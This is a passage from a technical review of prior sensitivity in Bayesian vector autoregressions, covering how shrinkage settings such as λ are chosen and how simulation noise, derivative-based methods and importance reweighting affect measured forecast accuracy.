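The data determine the product of λ and θ fairly well, with good values lying along a ridge where the product stays between 0.1 and 0.2, but they determine the individual values much less well. With θ held at 1, only small values of λ appear to work well, because the marginal likelihood falls by a factor of about 100 million as λ rises from 0.15 to 0.4. That fall equals about 0.13 per quarter in the log predictive score for all five series together. But λ can double to 0.3 with very little loss in marginal likelihood if θ is halved.

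The number of lags also interacts with the prior. Carriero and colleagues found that the best λ was slightly larger when the data favoured three or four lags than when they favoured 13. *Sensitivity Analysis of Priors in the Bayesian Dirichlet Auto-Regressive Moving Average Model* (2025) reports a sharper contrast for a model that forecasts shares of a total. When the model had more lags than it needed, the choice of prior affected the forecasts, and strong shrinkage helped. When it had too few, the forecasts were poor under every prior. A researcher who tested only the model with too few lags would have found no sensitivity to the prior and might have been reassured despite the poor forecasts.

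Testing all combinations soon requires a lot of computation. Five settings with six values each make 7,776 combinations, or more than 1.5 million fits over 200 dates. Kitagawa and Martinalli limited the number of fits by varying only two settings, and for two of their models they started with a coarse grid and refined it around the best point.

In *Macroeconomic Forecasting for the G7 countries under Uncertainty Shocks*, Sengupta, Singh and Chakraborty (2025) ran a much larger joint search over the number of lags and seven prior settings. For forecasts 12 months ahead, the best value of the overall scale was 0.2 in all seven countries. At 24 months it was 0.8 for France, 0.6 for Canada and 0.4 for Germany, and five of the seven countries needed more lags than at 12 months. A value that suits one horizon may therefore not suit another. It is hard to conclude more about any single setting,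 because several changed at once and a best value does not show how much worse the alternatives were. Their accuracy measure, as they define it, also sums squared errors in each variable's own units, so oil prices in dollars count for far more than unemployment rates.

### The best setting in hindsight

The lowest RMSFE on the grid is a useful benchmark, but a forecaster could not have known in advance which λ would produce it, and some of its advantage is due to chance. If ten settings were equally accurate and their measured scores differed only by independent noise, the best would look about 1.5 standard errors better than average. Chance matters less in a search over λ alone, because neighbouring values of λ give similar forecasts, and more in a search over many settings.

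Sengupta and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing their settings with forecasts from the training sample only. Another solution is to choose λ anew at each forecast date. At date t the forecaster picks the value with the best record so far,

$$\hat\lambda_t=\arg\max_{\lambda}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\log p(y_s\mid y_{1:s-1},\lambda),$$

and uses it for the next forecast. The sum is the log marginal likelihood of the data up to t, so this is the same as maximising the marginal likelihood at every date, which is what Carriero and colleagues did. A forecaster who cares about another horizon can pick the λ with the lowest past RMSFE at that horizon.

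It helps to report forecast accuracy for the usual λ, the λ chosen anew at each date, and the fixed λ that did best in hindsight. If the usual value did about as well as the best one, no other fixed value on the grid would have helped much. If the best value did much better and the λ chosen at each date did not, the setting mattered but past data were a poor guide to the best value. The λ chosen at each date can also beat the best fixed value, because it can change over time.

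Even the usual value reflects some hindsight. Carriero and colleagues suggest that standard settings such as λ = 0.2 do well partly because economists chose them for how well they forecast. A test on US macroeconomic data may therefore make the usual value look safer than it would be on a new kind of data.

### When simulation noise looks like prior sensitivity

The one-step predictive density has an exact formula under some priors, including the one Giannone and colleagues used. Most other models need simulation, in which the computer draws thousands of parameter values from the posterior, so different random numbers give slightly different scores. Gustafsson and Villani (2026), in *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers*, show that this noise can be large enough to change which prior looks best.

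They fitted a VAR with four lags to US growth, inflation and the federal funds rate, the Federal Reserve's policy interest rate. The first 43 quarters, up to the end of 1969, served as training data, and they scored one-step forecasts for the 200 quarters from 1970 to 2019. They varied λ and held the other settings fixed. The usual estimator takes M draws of the parameters, written here as β, from the posterior before each quarter and averages the density of the outcome over them:

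$$\hat p_t=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y_t\mid\beta^{(m)},y_{1:t-1}).$$

The score is the sum of the logarithms of these averages. Gustafsson and Villani ran the exercise five times with 5,000 draws per quarter, changing only the random seed. The λ with the highest score was 0.40 in the first run, then 0.80, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.45. A researcher who ran it once could have reported that the data supported fairly strong or fairly weak shrinkage, depending on the seed. This may be partly because the score changes slowly near its peak, so a little noise can move the maximum a long way. The five values therefore do not show how much accuracy a forecaster would lose by using 0.30 instead of 0.55.

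Most of the trouble comes from outliers. When an outcome lies far out in the tail, nearly all the draws give it almost no density, and the average depends on the few that give it the most. The estimate of the density is right on average, but its logarithm is too low, because an underestimate lowers the logarithm by more than an equal overestimate raises it. For large M,

$$\text{Bias}(\log\hat p_t)\approx-\frac{\text{Var}(\hat p_t)}{2p_t^2},$$

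where p is the true density. The variance of the logarithm is about twice the size of the bias. If the standard deviation of p̂ is half of p, for instance, the log score is too low by about 0.125 on average and has a standard deviation of about 0.5.

Gustafsson and Villani also derive the bias for a simple normal model and find that it grows exponentially with the squared distance of the outcome from the centre of the forecast. For example, if a single variable has an uncertain mean whose posterior variance is one quarter of the noise variance, their formula gives about 14 times as much bias for an outcome three standard deviations from the centre as for one that is one standard deviation away.

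In the US data, much of the noise came from a single quarter, 1980Q3. In a period when Paul Volcker's Federal Reserve was tightening policy to bring down inflation, the federal funds rate was unexpectedly low that quarter, and the model gave the outcome an extremely low density. When Gustafsson and Villani estimated the quarter's score 200 times at λ = 0.5, the estimates varied enormously and most were too low. Even with 20,000 draws, this one quarter could make the total score differ by four or five log units between runs. By a common rule of thumb, a gap of that size would be strong evidence for one model over another.

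Their alternative uses the fact that the log marginal likelihood is a chain of one-step log scores. Subtracting the part of the chain that belongs to the training data leaves the score for the test period:

$$\sum_{t=t_0+1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1})=\log p(y_{1:T})-\log p(y_{1:t_0}).$$

With t₀ = 43 and T = 243, a researcher needs two marginal likelihoods for each λ instead of 200 simulations. In the same five runs, the best λ under this estimator was 0.50 once and 0.55 four times.

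The marginal likelihoods themselves still need estimating. Siddhartha Chib's method from 1995 does this by rearranging Bayes' theorem:

$$p(y_{1:t})=\frac{p(y_{1:t}\mid\beta^*)\,p(\beta^*)}{p(\beta^*\mid y_{1:t})}.$$

The equation holds for any parameter value β*, so the researcher can pick one near the centre of the posterior, where draws are plentiful. Only the denominator requires simulation. An outlier such as 1980Q3 enters directly through the likelihood in the numerator, which has an exact formula.

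Giving the model fat-tailed shocks also reduces the noise, because an outlier then has a reasonable density under most draws. Gustafsson and Villani repeated the comparison with t-distributed errors with five degrees of freedom, using 2,000 draws and 50 runs. They also tried bridge sampling, a more general way to estimate a marginal likelihood.

| Estimator | Mean total score | Standard deviation across runs | Time per run |
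|---|---|---|---|
| Usual (average over draws) | −921.34 | 0.54 | 27.0 seconds |
| Two marginal likelihoods, Chib's method | −921.22 | 0.14 | 2.5 seconds |
| Two marginal likelihoods, bridge sampling | −921.20 | 0.09 | 470.5 seconds |

Chib's method was about four times as precise as the usual estimator and took less than a tenth of the time. The usual estimator would need about 15 times as many draws to match that precision. Bridge sampling was the most precise but relied on a slower way of drawing from the posterior. Bridge sampling suits models for which Chib's method is unavailable.

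Gustafsson and Villani found the same problem in a small regression where they could calculate the exact answer. The data were finishing times in 35 Scottish hill races, and the two models differed only in their priors, one with mild shrinkage and one with almost none. Over 400 runs, the usual treatment of outlying races gave overlapping scores for the two priors, so the preferred prior could depend on the random seed. When they used marginal likelihoods for those races instead, the scores separated clearly.

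A significance test on a single run accounts for the variability that the noise adds to the score differences, but it cannot detect the bias. A simple precaution is to repeat the whole grid with several seeds and plot all the curves. If the curves for different seeds are as far apart as the scores for different settings, the apparent sensitivity may be only noise.

For a single quarter without an outlier, the usual estimator, which averages over draws, is still more accurate than the difference between two marginal likelihoods, because the difference contains two independent simulation errors instead of one. Over a long period the difference is more accurate, because its error stays about the same while the usual estimator adds a new error every quarter. But the usual estimator can score one variable on its own or a forecast four quarters ahead, whereas the two marginal likelihoods give only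 the joint one-step score for all the series. They also assume that λ stays fixed, so a forecaster who chooses it anew at each date needs further marginal likelihoods wherever it changes. In very large models, an accurate marginal likelihood may be hard to obtain.

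## Measuring sensitivity without refitting

A grid over several settings can require more than a million fits, but a single fit can provide some of the same information. One method calculates how fast the forecast changes as a setting changes, and another reweights the simulated parameter values to reflect a different prior. Both are fast, but they measure how much forecasts change, and assessing their accuracy requires a further step.

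### Differentiating the sampler

Chan and colleagues used automatic differentiation, in which a program calculates derivatives alongside its ordinary output. Any program is a sequence of simple operations, such as multiplying numbers or inverting a matrix, and each has a known derivative. The software applies the chain rule at every step, so it produces both the forecast and the slope of the forecast with respect to each prior setting.

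The obvious alternative is to rerun the model with a slightly different setting and compare the results. This takes at least one extra run per setting, and the size of the change is hard to choose, because the difference in results is mostly simulation noise if the change is small and gives a biased slope if it is large. Some simulation routines also accept or reject proposed values, so a tiny change in a setting can change whether a value is accepted and make the output jump.

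The VAR simulation uses a Gibbs sampler, which draws the coefficients given the current error covariances, then the covariances given those coefficients, and repeats this thousands of times. Once the underlying random numbers are fixed, each draw changes smoothly with the prior settings. In the one-coefficient model used earlier, with least squares estimate b and error variance s², the sampler draws

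$$\beta=m+\sqrt{V}\,Z,\qquad m=\frac{\kappa b}{\kappa+s^2},\qquad V=\frac{\kappa s^2}{\kappa+s^2},$$

where Z is a standard normal random number. With Z held fixed, the derivative is

$$\frac{d\beta}{d\kappa}=\frac{dm}{d\kappa}+\frac{1}{2\sqrt V}\frac{dV}{d\kappa}\,Z.$$

If s² = 1, κ = 0.25 and b = 1, both derivatives on the right equal 0.64. The slope is 1.36 for a draw with Z = 1 and −0.08 for a draw with Z = −1. The average slope over all draws is 0.64, the slope of the posterior mean. In a VAR, each coefficient draw also depends on the previous covariance draw, so the program carries the derivatives from one iteration to the next.

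The forecasts come from the same draws. In a VAR with one lag, the simulated value h quarters ahead is b + By + CZ, where b now holds the intercepts, y is the previous quarter's value and C is a matrix square root of the error covariance. Its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial y_{T+h}}{\partial\kappa}=\frac{\partial b}{\partial\kappa}+\frac{\partial B}{\partial\kappa}\,y_{T+h-1}+B\,\frac{\partial y_{T+h-1}}{\partial\kappa}+\frac{\partial C}{\partial\kappa}\,Z_h.$$

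The third term passes on the change in the previous quarter's forecast. The average over all draws is the derivative of the point forecast.

Interval forecasts need a different approach, because a program finds quantiles by sorting the draws, and sorting is not a smooth operation. Chan and colleagues used the implicit function theorem. The 16% quantile q satisfies F(q; κ) = 0.16, where F is the predictive distribution function. If κ changes, q must change by just enough to keep the equation true, so

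$$\frac{dq}{d\kappa}=-\frac{\partial F(q;\kappa)/\partial\kappa}{f(q;\kappa)},$$

where f is the predictive density. Both parts are averages of normal distributions over the draws, which are easy to calculate. The same theorem gives derivatives for cluster priors in *Evaluating Sensitivity to the Stick-Breaking Prior in Bayesian Nonparametrics (Rejoinder)* (2023).

### Results for a three-variable VAR

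Chan and colleagues applied the method to a VAR for US GDP growth, the interest rate and the unemployment rate, with quarterly data from 1954 to 2017. These are the changes in next quarter's forecasts, in percentage points, when κ rises by 0.01 from its usual 0.04:

| Start of sample | GDP growth | Interest rate | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | −0.026 | 0.008 | 0.04 |
| 1989 | −0.24 | 0.075 | 0.4 |

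The forecasts are nearly ten times as sensitive in the shorter sample, which has a little under half as many quarters. Sample size alone probably does not explain this, because in the one-coefficient model, raising the error variance by a factor of 2.2 raises the slope by at most the same factor. The predictors may also have varied less after 1989, which would make the coefficients harder to estimate.

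The priors on the intercepts and the error covariance hardly mattered. In the full sample, raising the intercepts' prior variance by one unit moved the forecasts by around 0.00001 points, and raising the covariance setting by one unit moved them by around 0.001. These units are not comparable, because one unit is 1% of the usual intercept variance of 100, while adding 0.01 to κ changes it by 25%. Multiplying each derivative by the setting's usual value puts them on the same proportional scale. The result is about −0.10 for the effect of κ on the GDP forecast and around 0.001 for each of the other two settings. Shrinkage of the lag coefficients still matters most, but by a factor of about a hundred rather than the hundreds of thousands implied by the raw derivative for the intercepts.

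Sensitivity also decreased as the forecast horizon grew, especially in the shorter sample. Chan and colleagues suggest this is because long-range forecasts approach the long-run average of each series. The data usually determine that average better than they determine individual coefficients.

### Reweighting the draws

Power-scaling changes the strength of a prior by raising its density to a power α. Values above one strengthen the prior and values below one weaken it. For a normal prior with mean zero and variance κ,

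$$p(\beta)^{\alpha}\propto\left[\exp\left(-\frac{\beta^2}{2\kappa}\right)\right]^{\alpha}=\exp\left(-\frac{\beta^2}{2(\kappa/\alpha)}\right),$$

so the new prior is normal with variance κ/α. Doubling λ multiplies the variance by four and corresponds to α = 0.25.

*Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) shows how to estimate the effect of raising the prior p(β) to a power α without refitting the model. The likelihood is the same under both priors, so it cancels from the ratio of the two posteriors, and each existing draw β gets the weight p(β)^(α−1). The weighted average of the forecasts from these draws estimates the forecast under the new prior. The method needs only the draws and their prior densities, and the software package *priorsense* (2026) implements it.

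Reweighting fails when a few draws get nearly all the weight. One check is the effective sample size, which *Efficient Prior Sensitivity and Tipping-point Analysis for Medical Research* (2025) defines as one divided by the sum of the squared normalised weights. For 1,000 draws, it ranges from 1, when one draw has all the weight, to 1,000, when all the weights are equal. *Adaptive clinical trial design with delayed treatment effects using elicited prior distributions* (2025) advises reporting it with every reweighted result.

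Kallioinen and colleagues use Pareto smoothing, which fits a curve to the largest weights and replaces them with more stable values. The fit also gives k̂, which describes how heavy the tail of the weights is. According to *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015), the weights have finite variance when k is below 0.5, smoothed results remain usable up to about 0.7, and results beyond that are unreliable. A newer rule in *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) lowers the limit when there are few draws, for example to 0.67 for 1,000.

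For a single coefficient with a normal prior, when the new prior is looser, k equals (1 − α)(1 − w), where w is the weight on the data. With s² = 1 and κ = 0.25, w is 0.2, so doubling λ gives k = 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The importance weights then have infinite variance, although smoothing can still make them usable. Moving to a tighter prior is safer because the importance weights are bounded. A forecaster who plans to reweight therefore has some reason to run the model with a fairly loose prior.

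Large models are much harder to reweight, because each draw's weight is the product of contributions from all its coefficients. For independent coefficients of the kind just described, with true values that vary as the prior assumes, raising λ by 12% reduces the effective sample to about 30% of the draws with 40 coefficients and about 0.3% with 200. Reweighting all the coefficients of a large VAR can therefore fail even for a modest change in λ.

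The draws also provide a slope directly. If h(θ) is the forecast that a given set of parameters implies, then at α = 1

$$\frac{d\,E[h(\theta)\mid y]}{d\log\alpha}=\text{Cov}\big(\log p(\theta),\,h(\theta)\mid y\big).$$

In the one-coefficient example, the covariance is −0.16, so strengthening the prior by 1% lowers the posterior mean by about 0.0016. A forecaster can estimate a derivative this way without automatic differentiation, but the estimate gets noisier as the number of coefficients grows.

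Kallioinen and colleagues also raise the likelihood to a power, which resembles adding or removing data. If the posterior responds to changes in both the prior and the likelihood, the two may conflict. If it responds mainly to changes in the prior, the data may contain little information about that parameter. In one example, they predicted body fat from 13 measurements, with the same normal prior on every coefficient. Their diagnostic flagged only the coefficient for wrist circumference. Wrists vary much less than measurements such as waist circumference, so the same prior shrank the wrist coefficient more. Adjusting the priors for the scale of each measurement changed that coefficient from −1.45 to −1.86. The ratio of σ̂ terms in the Minnesota prior guards against the same problem.

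With a hierarchical prior, they recommend raising only the top-level prior to a power, because changing several levels at once can have opposing effects. They also warn against adjusting priors repeatedly until the warnings disappear.

### Small changes and large ones

The methods so far mostly measure local sensitivity, the effect of small changes around one setting. Global sensitivity is the largest difference that any setting in a plausible range could make. *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* (2017) explains that a local slope approximates the effect over a range only where the relationship is roughly linear.

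With s² = 1 and an observed estimate of 1, the posterior mean is κ/(κ + 1). At κ = 0.25 it is 0.2 and its slope is 0.64. A straight line from there predicts 0.2 + 0.64 × 0.75 = 0.68 at κ = 1, but the true value is 0.50. Using the slope with respect to log κ gives 0.42, which is closer. For a decrease to κ = 0.0625, where the true value is 0.06, the slope with respect to κ is more accurate, giving 0.08 compared with −0.02 for the slope with respect to log κ.

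Linear extrapolation fails badly with the estimates from the 1989 sample. Doubling λ from 0.2 to 0.4 raises κ by 0.12. At a slope of 0.4 percentage points for each 0.01 increase in κ, this would add 4.8 points to the next quarter's unemployment forecast. Unemployment was then about 4%, so the slope cannot hold over that range.

A small slope can also mislead. At λ = 10 in the one-coefficient example, a 1% change in κ moves the posterior mean by only 0.0001, but the posterior mean is 0.99 there and 0.2 at λ = 0.5. A forecaster who starts with an extremely loose prior, which barely shrinks the coefficient, may wrongly conclude that shrinkage makes no difference.

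Kallioinen and colleagues found something similar in a study of 50 children with ear infections. A prior that assumed the children differed little from each other gave an estimated drug effect of −1.14, compared with −1.55 under a standard prior, but the diagnostic for that coefficient was only 0.01, below their warning threshold of 0.05. The diagnostic did give a warning for the parameter for differences between children, so a modeller who checked all the parameters would have found the problem.

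Global methods examine the whole range, but they have usually required many more fits. Odnoblyudova, Dellaporta and Briol (2026), in *A computationally-tractable measure of global sensitivity for sampling-based Bayesian inference*, propose one that reuses the draws from a single fit. If only the prior changes, from p₀ to p₁, their measure is

$$E\left[\left\lVert\nabla\log p_0(\theta)-\nabla\log p_1(\theta)\right\rVert^2\mid y\right],$$

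where the average is over the original posterior. It compares how steeply the two log densities rise or fall at each draw. A search then finds the prior in the chosen range with the largest value.

A test of the search used 62 years of June temperatures from Kilpisjärvi in Finland and a model that predicts each year from the previous five. The search was hundreds of times faster than the original simulation, which took about 15 seconds. Although the worst prior it found was tightly concentrated and far from the original one, the two priors gave almost the same predictions. This is limited evidence about strong shrinkage, because even the tightest prior in the range had a standard deviation of 1.25 on each lag coefficient, more than six times Litterman's 0.2. The search also looked for the largest change in the posterior rather than in the predictions, so some other prior might have changed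 the predictions more.

For models with many prior settings, *Variance-based sensitivity of Bayesian inverse problems to the prior distribution* (2023) suggests screening the settings with derivatives taken across their ranges before a fuller global analysis. A forecaster could similarly use local slopes to choose which settings to include in a grid, as long as they don't rule out a setting just because its slope is small at one value.

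### From forecasts to accuracy

The derivatives also show how accuracy responds, once the outcomes are known. Let ŷ be the forecast and e = y − ŷ its error. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d\,e^2}{d\kappa}=-2e\,\frac{d\hat y}{d\kappa},\qquad \frac{d\,\text{MSFE}}{d\kappa}=-\frac2N\sum_{t=1}^{N}e_t\,\frac{d\hat y_t}{d\kappa}.$$

This is the earlier formula for a shifted forecast without its δ² term, which is negligible for small changes. The slope of the MSFE is zero at the κ that minimizes it, so the effects in different quarters must cancel exactly there, even if every individual forecast is highly sensitive. How much the MSFE rises as κ moves away from this value depends on how sharply the MSFE curves.

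If changing a prior setting hardly moves the forecasts, it can hardly change their RMSFE. The RMSFEs of two settings cannot differ by more than the root mean squared difference between their forecasts. If that difference is 0.03 points, changing the setting can raise or lower the RMSFE by at most 0.03 points.

Kallioinen and colleagues fitted a flexible curve to head acceleration in a simulated motorcycle crash. After they widened one prior, further changes to the priors barely affected the predictions, but the sensitivity of all four parameters they checked stayed above the warning threshold.

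*Estimating and Forecasting the Smoking-Attributable Mortality Fraction for Both Genders Jointly* (2019) used a screen of this kind before testing forecast accuracy. The screen calculated how strongly the model's global parameters responded to each prior setting. The researchers then changed the settings with the largest scaled slopes and repeated their out-of-sample forecasts for three five-year periods. Accuracy barely changed in any of the four cases.

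In another example, the warning did coincide with worse predictions. Kallioinen and colleagues predicted crime rates in 47 US states from 15 variables, using two priors on the share of variation the model explains. Both priors had a mean of 0.3, but one was much more concentrated. The sensitivity diagnostic was 0.17 under the concentrated prior and 0.02 under the looser one. The total log predictive score was also worse under the concentrated prior, at −326.7 compared with −318.9. These scores came from leaving out one state at a time, so they do not test forecasts of the future. Each had a standard error of 4.4, which does not directly give the uncertainty of the difference between them.

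### Using derivatives to choose settings

A forecaster can also use derivatives to search for better settings. An optimisation routine calculates the slope of an accuracy measure, changes the settings in the direction of improvement and repeats until it finds no further gain. In *Efficient Selection of Hyperparameters in Large Bayesian VARs Using Automatic Differentiation*, Chan, Jacobi and Zhu (2019) used this method to maximise the marginal likelihood of a VAR of 18 US series.

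With three settings, the search took 27 seconds and a grid with 60 values of each setting took 138 seconds. A coarser grid with 30 values of each took 18 seconds, so a search that uses derivatives is not always faster in a small problem. With five settings, the search took 32 seconds and the finer grid would have taken 496,800 seconds, or nearly six days. Unlike a grid, the search does not show how many other combinations are nearly as good, which matters when settings offset each other, as λ and θ do in the Minnesota prior.

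The first three settings were the overall scale, the rate at which the prior tightens at longer lags, and the prior variance of the intercepts. The other two governed the error covariance. The table shows the full-sample choices for λ and the lag exponent d, and the RMSFEs of one-quarter forecasts from 1985 to 2018 relative to those from the usual settings. For those forecasts, Chan and colleagues chose the settings again each quarter using only past data.

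| | Usual settings | Three chosen | All five chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Lag exponent d | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| RMSFE, GDP growth | 1 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| RMSFE, inflation | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| RMSFE, federal funds rate | 1 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| RMSFE, unemployment | 1 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The usual λ was already close to the best value, so most of the improvement from choosing three settings probably came from stronger shrinkage at longer lags. At d = 0.5 the prior standard deviation on the fourth lag is half that on the first, while at d = 1.6 it is about a ninth. Litterman's d = 1 already shrinks longer lags more than d = 0.5 does, so the gains over it might be smaller.

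Choosing the covariance settings as well reduced some errors further. In one-quarter point forecasts, the extra gain must come from the different coefficient settings that the joint search selected, such as a smaller λ, because with this prior the posterior means of the coefficients do not depend on the two covariance settings.

Most models have no exact formula for the marginal likelihood, so Chan, Jacobi and Zhu differentiated two simulation estimates of it, including Chib's method, in *An Automated Prior Robustness Analysis in Bayesian Model Comparison* (2019). Storing every intermediate derivative can exhaust an ordinary computer's memory, so they arranged the calculation to keep as few as possible. When they compared two VARs, the one with fat-tailed errors had a higher marginal likelihood than the one with normal errors across a wide range of prior settings. But in models of daily returns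 on nine exchange rates, the evidence for a particular number of common factors changed noticeably with some settings.

A setting that improves the marginal likelihood may not improve forecasts of the variable a forecaster cares about. In the 18-variable VAR, choosing all five settings instead of three raised the average gain in joint log score over the usual settings from 0.909 to 1.037 for one-quarter-ahead forecasts. But the gain fell from 0.033 to 0.025 for inflation alone and from 0.027 to 0.018 for the federal funds rate.

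## Overall shrinkage strength in vector autoregressions

Forecasters usually set λ, which controls the overall shrinkage strength in a VAR, by convention, past forecast accuracy, fit to past data, or the marginal likelihood. Giannone and colleagues found that conventional values raised the mean squared forecast error (MSFE) by up to 20% compared with their own method. Carriero and colleagues found that choosing λ from the data lowered the root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE) by only 1.41% on average. These results are closer than the percentages suggest, because the 20% is a maximum rather than an average and corresponds to a rise of about 10% in RMSFE.

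### Four ways to set λ

The easiest way to set overall shrinkage is to copy a value from earlier work, usually the 0.2 that Sims and Zha recommended in 1998. They also recommended a tightness of one for each of the two long-run priors, which add artificial observations to the data to express the belief that a no-change forecast is good at the start of the sample. Fixed values need no computation, but they stay the same whether the model has three variables or a hundred.

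Litterman's method is to choose the λ that has produced the most accurate forecasts in the past. In the version Giannone and colleagues tested, the forecaster measures errors over the previous five years relative to those of a no-change forecast, averages them over all variables and over horizons of one to four quarters, and picks the λ with the lowest average. Five years contain only 20 quarters, so chance can strongly affect the choice. The forecaster must also decide how many years, horizons and variables to include.

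Giannone, Reichlin and Banbura, in *Large Bayesian VARs*, tied λ to the number of variables by setting a target for the model's fit to past data. They fitted a three-variable VAR by least squares and then tightened the prior on each larger VAR until it fitted the same three variables equally closely. Siriprapanukul (2010), in *Forecasting with Bayesian VARs*, sets out the measure of fit as

$$\text{Fit}(\lambda)=\frac13\sum_{i}\frac{\text{MSE}_i(\lambda)}{\text{MSE}_i(0)},$$

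where i runs over employment, consumer prices and the federal funds rate, and each MSE is the mean squared one-month error within the estimation sample. The denominator is the error of the random walk, which corresponds to λ = 0. A larger model can fit the sample more closely, so it needs a smaller λ to hit the target. The rule gave 0.262 for seven variables, 0.108 for 20 and 0.035 for 131, with no shrinkage at all for three. Its weakness is that the small least squares model may itself overfit, in which case the target is too generous for every larger model.

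The marginal likelihood avoids these decisions. A forecaster can simply take the λ that maximises it, or can put a prior on λ and work with the posterior,

$$p(\lambda\mid y)\propto p(y\mid\lambda)\,p(\lambda).$$

Giannone and colleagues took the second route. Their program draws λ from this posterior, then draws the coefficients given that λ, and repeats, so the forecasts allow for uncertainty about λ. Criteria such as Akaike's cannot replace the marginal likelihood here, because they penalise a model for its number of parameters, which is the same at every λ. They would therefore always favour the loosest prior.

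### Fit and penalty

With the prior that Giannone and colleagues use, the marginal likelihood has an exact formula. Simulation noise, which moved the best λ from run to run in Gustafsson and Villani's test, therefore plays no part in it. Apart from a constant, the formula splits into two factors:

$$p(y\mid\lambda)\propto\left(\frac{|V^{\text{prior}}|}{|V^{\text{post}}|}\right)^{(T-p+\nu)/2}\times\prod_{t=p+1}^{T}|V_{t\mid t-1}|^{-1/2}.$$

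The first factor is larger when the model fits the data better. V^prior is the residual variance the forecaster expected before seeing the data, V^post is the estimate afterwards, T − p is the number of quarters, and ν is a constant from the prior on the variances. With several variables, these variances are matrices, and the bars denote determinants. A looser prior lets the coefficients move towards their least-squares estimates, which reduces the residuals and raises this factor. V^post also includes a penalty for the distance between the coefficients and their prior means, and a tighter prior increases the penalty for a given distance.

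The second factor is the penalty for complexity. V_{t|t−1} is the variance of the forecast for quarter t, averaged over the prior for the residual variance:

$$V_{t\mid t-1}=V^{\text{prior}}\left[1+x_t'\Big(\sum_{s<t}x_sx_s'+\Omega^{-1}\Big)^{-1}x_t\right].$$

Here x is the vector of predictors and Ω contains the prior variances of the coefficients, which are proportional to λ². The term added to 1 measures uncertainty about the coefficients. It is largest when the prior is loose and there is little data.

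The earlier growth example, where the squared deviations sum to 20 and the least squares estimate is 0.6, shows the trade-off in numbers. If w is the weight on the data, the log marginal likelihood exceeds its value at λ = 0 by

$$\tfrac12\,w\times20\times0.6^2+\tfrac12\log(1-w).$$

The first term is the gain in fit and the second is the penalty.

| λ | Gain in fit | Penalty | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
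| 0.2 | 1.60 | 0.29 | 1.31 |
| 0.56 | 3.10 | 0.99 | 2.11 |
| 1 | 3.43 | 1.52 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 3.59 | 3.11 | 0.48 |

The maximum is at λ = 0.56. Above that, the fit hardly improves because the estimate is already close to least squares, but the penalty keeps growing. Any λ between 0.3 and 1 gives a value within about 0.3 of the maximum, so a single coefficient provides little information about λ.

With k unrelated coefficients that the data estimate equally precisely, the marginal likelihood is highest at

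$$w=1-\frac{k}{\sum_j z_j^2},$$

where z is a least squares estimate divided by its standard error. This is almost the James–Stein formula, which has k − 2 in place of k. It also explains why λ should fall as a model grows. Suppose 16 coefficients have an average z² of 4, which gives w = 0.75. If the forecaster adds 95 coefficients with an average z² of 1.1, barely more than pure noise would produce, the best w drops to 0.34. With unchanged standard errors, λ falls by a factor of 2.4.

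### Large differences in quarterly data

Giannone and colleagues compared three VARs of the US economy, each with five lags. The small one contains real GDP, the GDP deflator (a price index) and the federal funds rate. The medium one adds consumption, investment, hours worked and wages. The large one has 22 variables, including further labour market, financial and monetary series. Each equation has 16 coefficients in the small model, 36 in the medium one and 111 in the large one.

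Their prior on λ peaks at the conventional 0.2 but has a standard deviation of 0.4, so it allows much larger values. They also estimated the prior residual variances, which most forecasters take from separate regressions, and the tightness of the two long-run priors. Flat priors on the settings led to the same conclusions.

The evaluation produced 137 forecasts at each of two horizons. These are the MSFEs, with growth and inflation at annual rates:

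| | Small, least squares | Small, Bayesian | Medium, least squares | Medium, Bayesian | Large, Bayesian | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, one quarter | 13.57 | 9.61 | 19.18 | 7.97 | 8.18 | 10.23 |
| Inflation, one quarter | 1.54 | 1.32 | 2.27 | 1.35 | 1.10 | 5.19 |
| Interest rate, one quarter | 1.61 | 1.04 | 1.83 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| GDP, one year | 5.39 | 3.85 | 11.90 | 3.42 | 3.97 | 3.98 |
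| Inflation, one year | 1.61 | 1.45 | 2.22 | 1.58 | 0.96 | 4.65 |
| Interest rate, one year | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

Shrinkage lowered the MSFE for next quarter's GDP growth by 29% in the small, three-variable model and by 58% in the medium one. It raised the log predictive score for the same forecasts by 0.10 in the small model and 0.31 in the medium one.

The comparison with the random walk is more mixed. At a one-year horizon, the Bayesian VARs forecast the interest rate no better than the random walk did. They beat it by a wide margin on inflation because a random walk with drift in the price level forecasts inflation poorly. A simple rule that predicts next year's inflation from last year's had an MSFE of 1.24, better than the small and medium Bayesian VARs but worse than the large one.

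To see how λ changes with model size, Giannone and colleagues removed the long-run priors, fixed the prior residual variances and estimated λ alone on the full sample. Each increase in model size lowered both the most likely value of λ and the uncertainty about it. Both results follow from the formula above, since a larger model has more small coefficients and more coefficients from which to estimate λ.

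They then repeated the forecasts with the other three methods. Litterman's method gave MSFEs up to 40% higher than their own method did, and the fit target gave MSFEs up to 65% higher, with the largest increases for inflation. Fixed conventional values did better than either, with MSFEs up to 20% higher in the small and medium models and not noticeably higher in the large one.

A method that uses the data can therefore do worse than a fixed number. Giannone and colleagues were somewhat surprised by how well the fixed values did. Their explanation was that the values came from a rough maximisation of the marginal likelihood, as Sims and Zha had told them privately.

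Prior settings that work well for forecasting can still distort other results. In a separate test on 500 simulated data sets, the Bayesian VAR estimated most responses to a change in monetary policy much more accurately than least squares did. But its estimated interest rate returned to normal too slowly, which Giannone and colleagues traced to a long-run prior that they considered very important for forecast accuracy.

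### Small differences in monthly data

Carriero and colleagues used 18 monthly US series and 13 lags, which makes 235 coefficients per equation. Their first estimation sample contained 143 months, and they forecast up to a year ahead from 1986 onwards. The benchmark used the conventional values of 0.2 for λ and one for both long-run priors. For the alternative, they used the marginal likelihood to choose λ at each date from a grid of 16 values.

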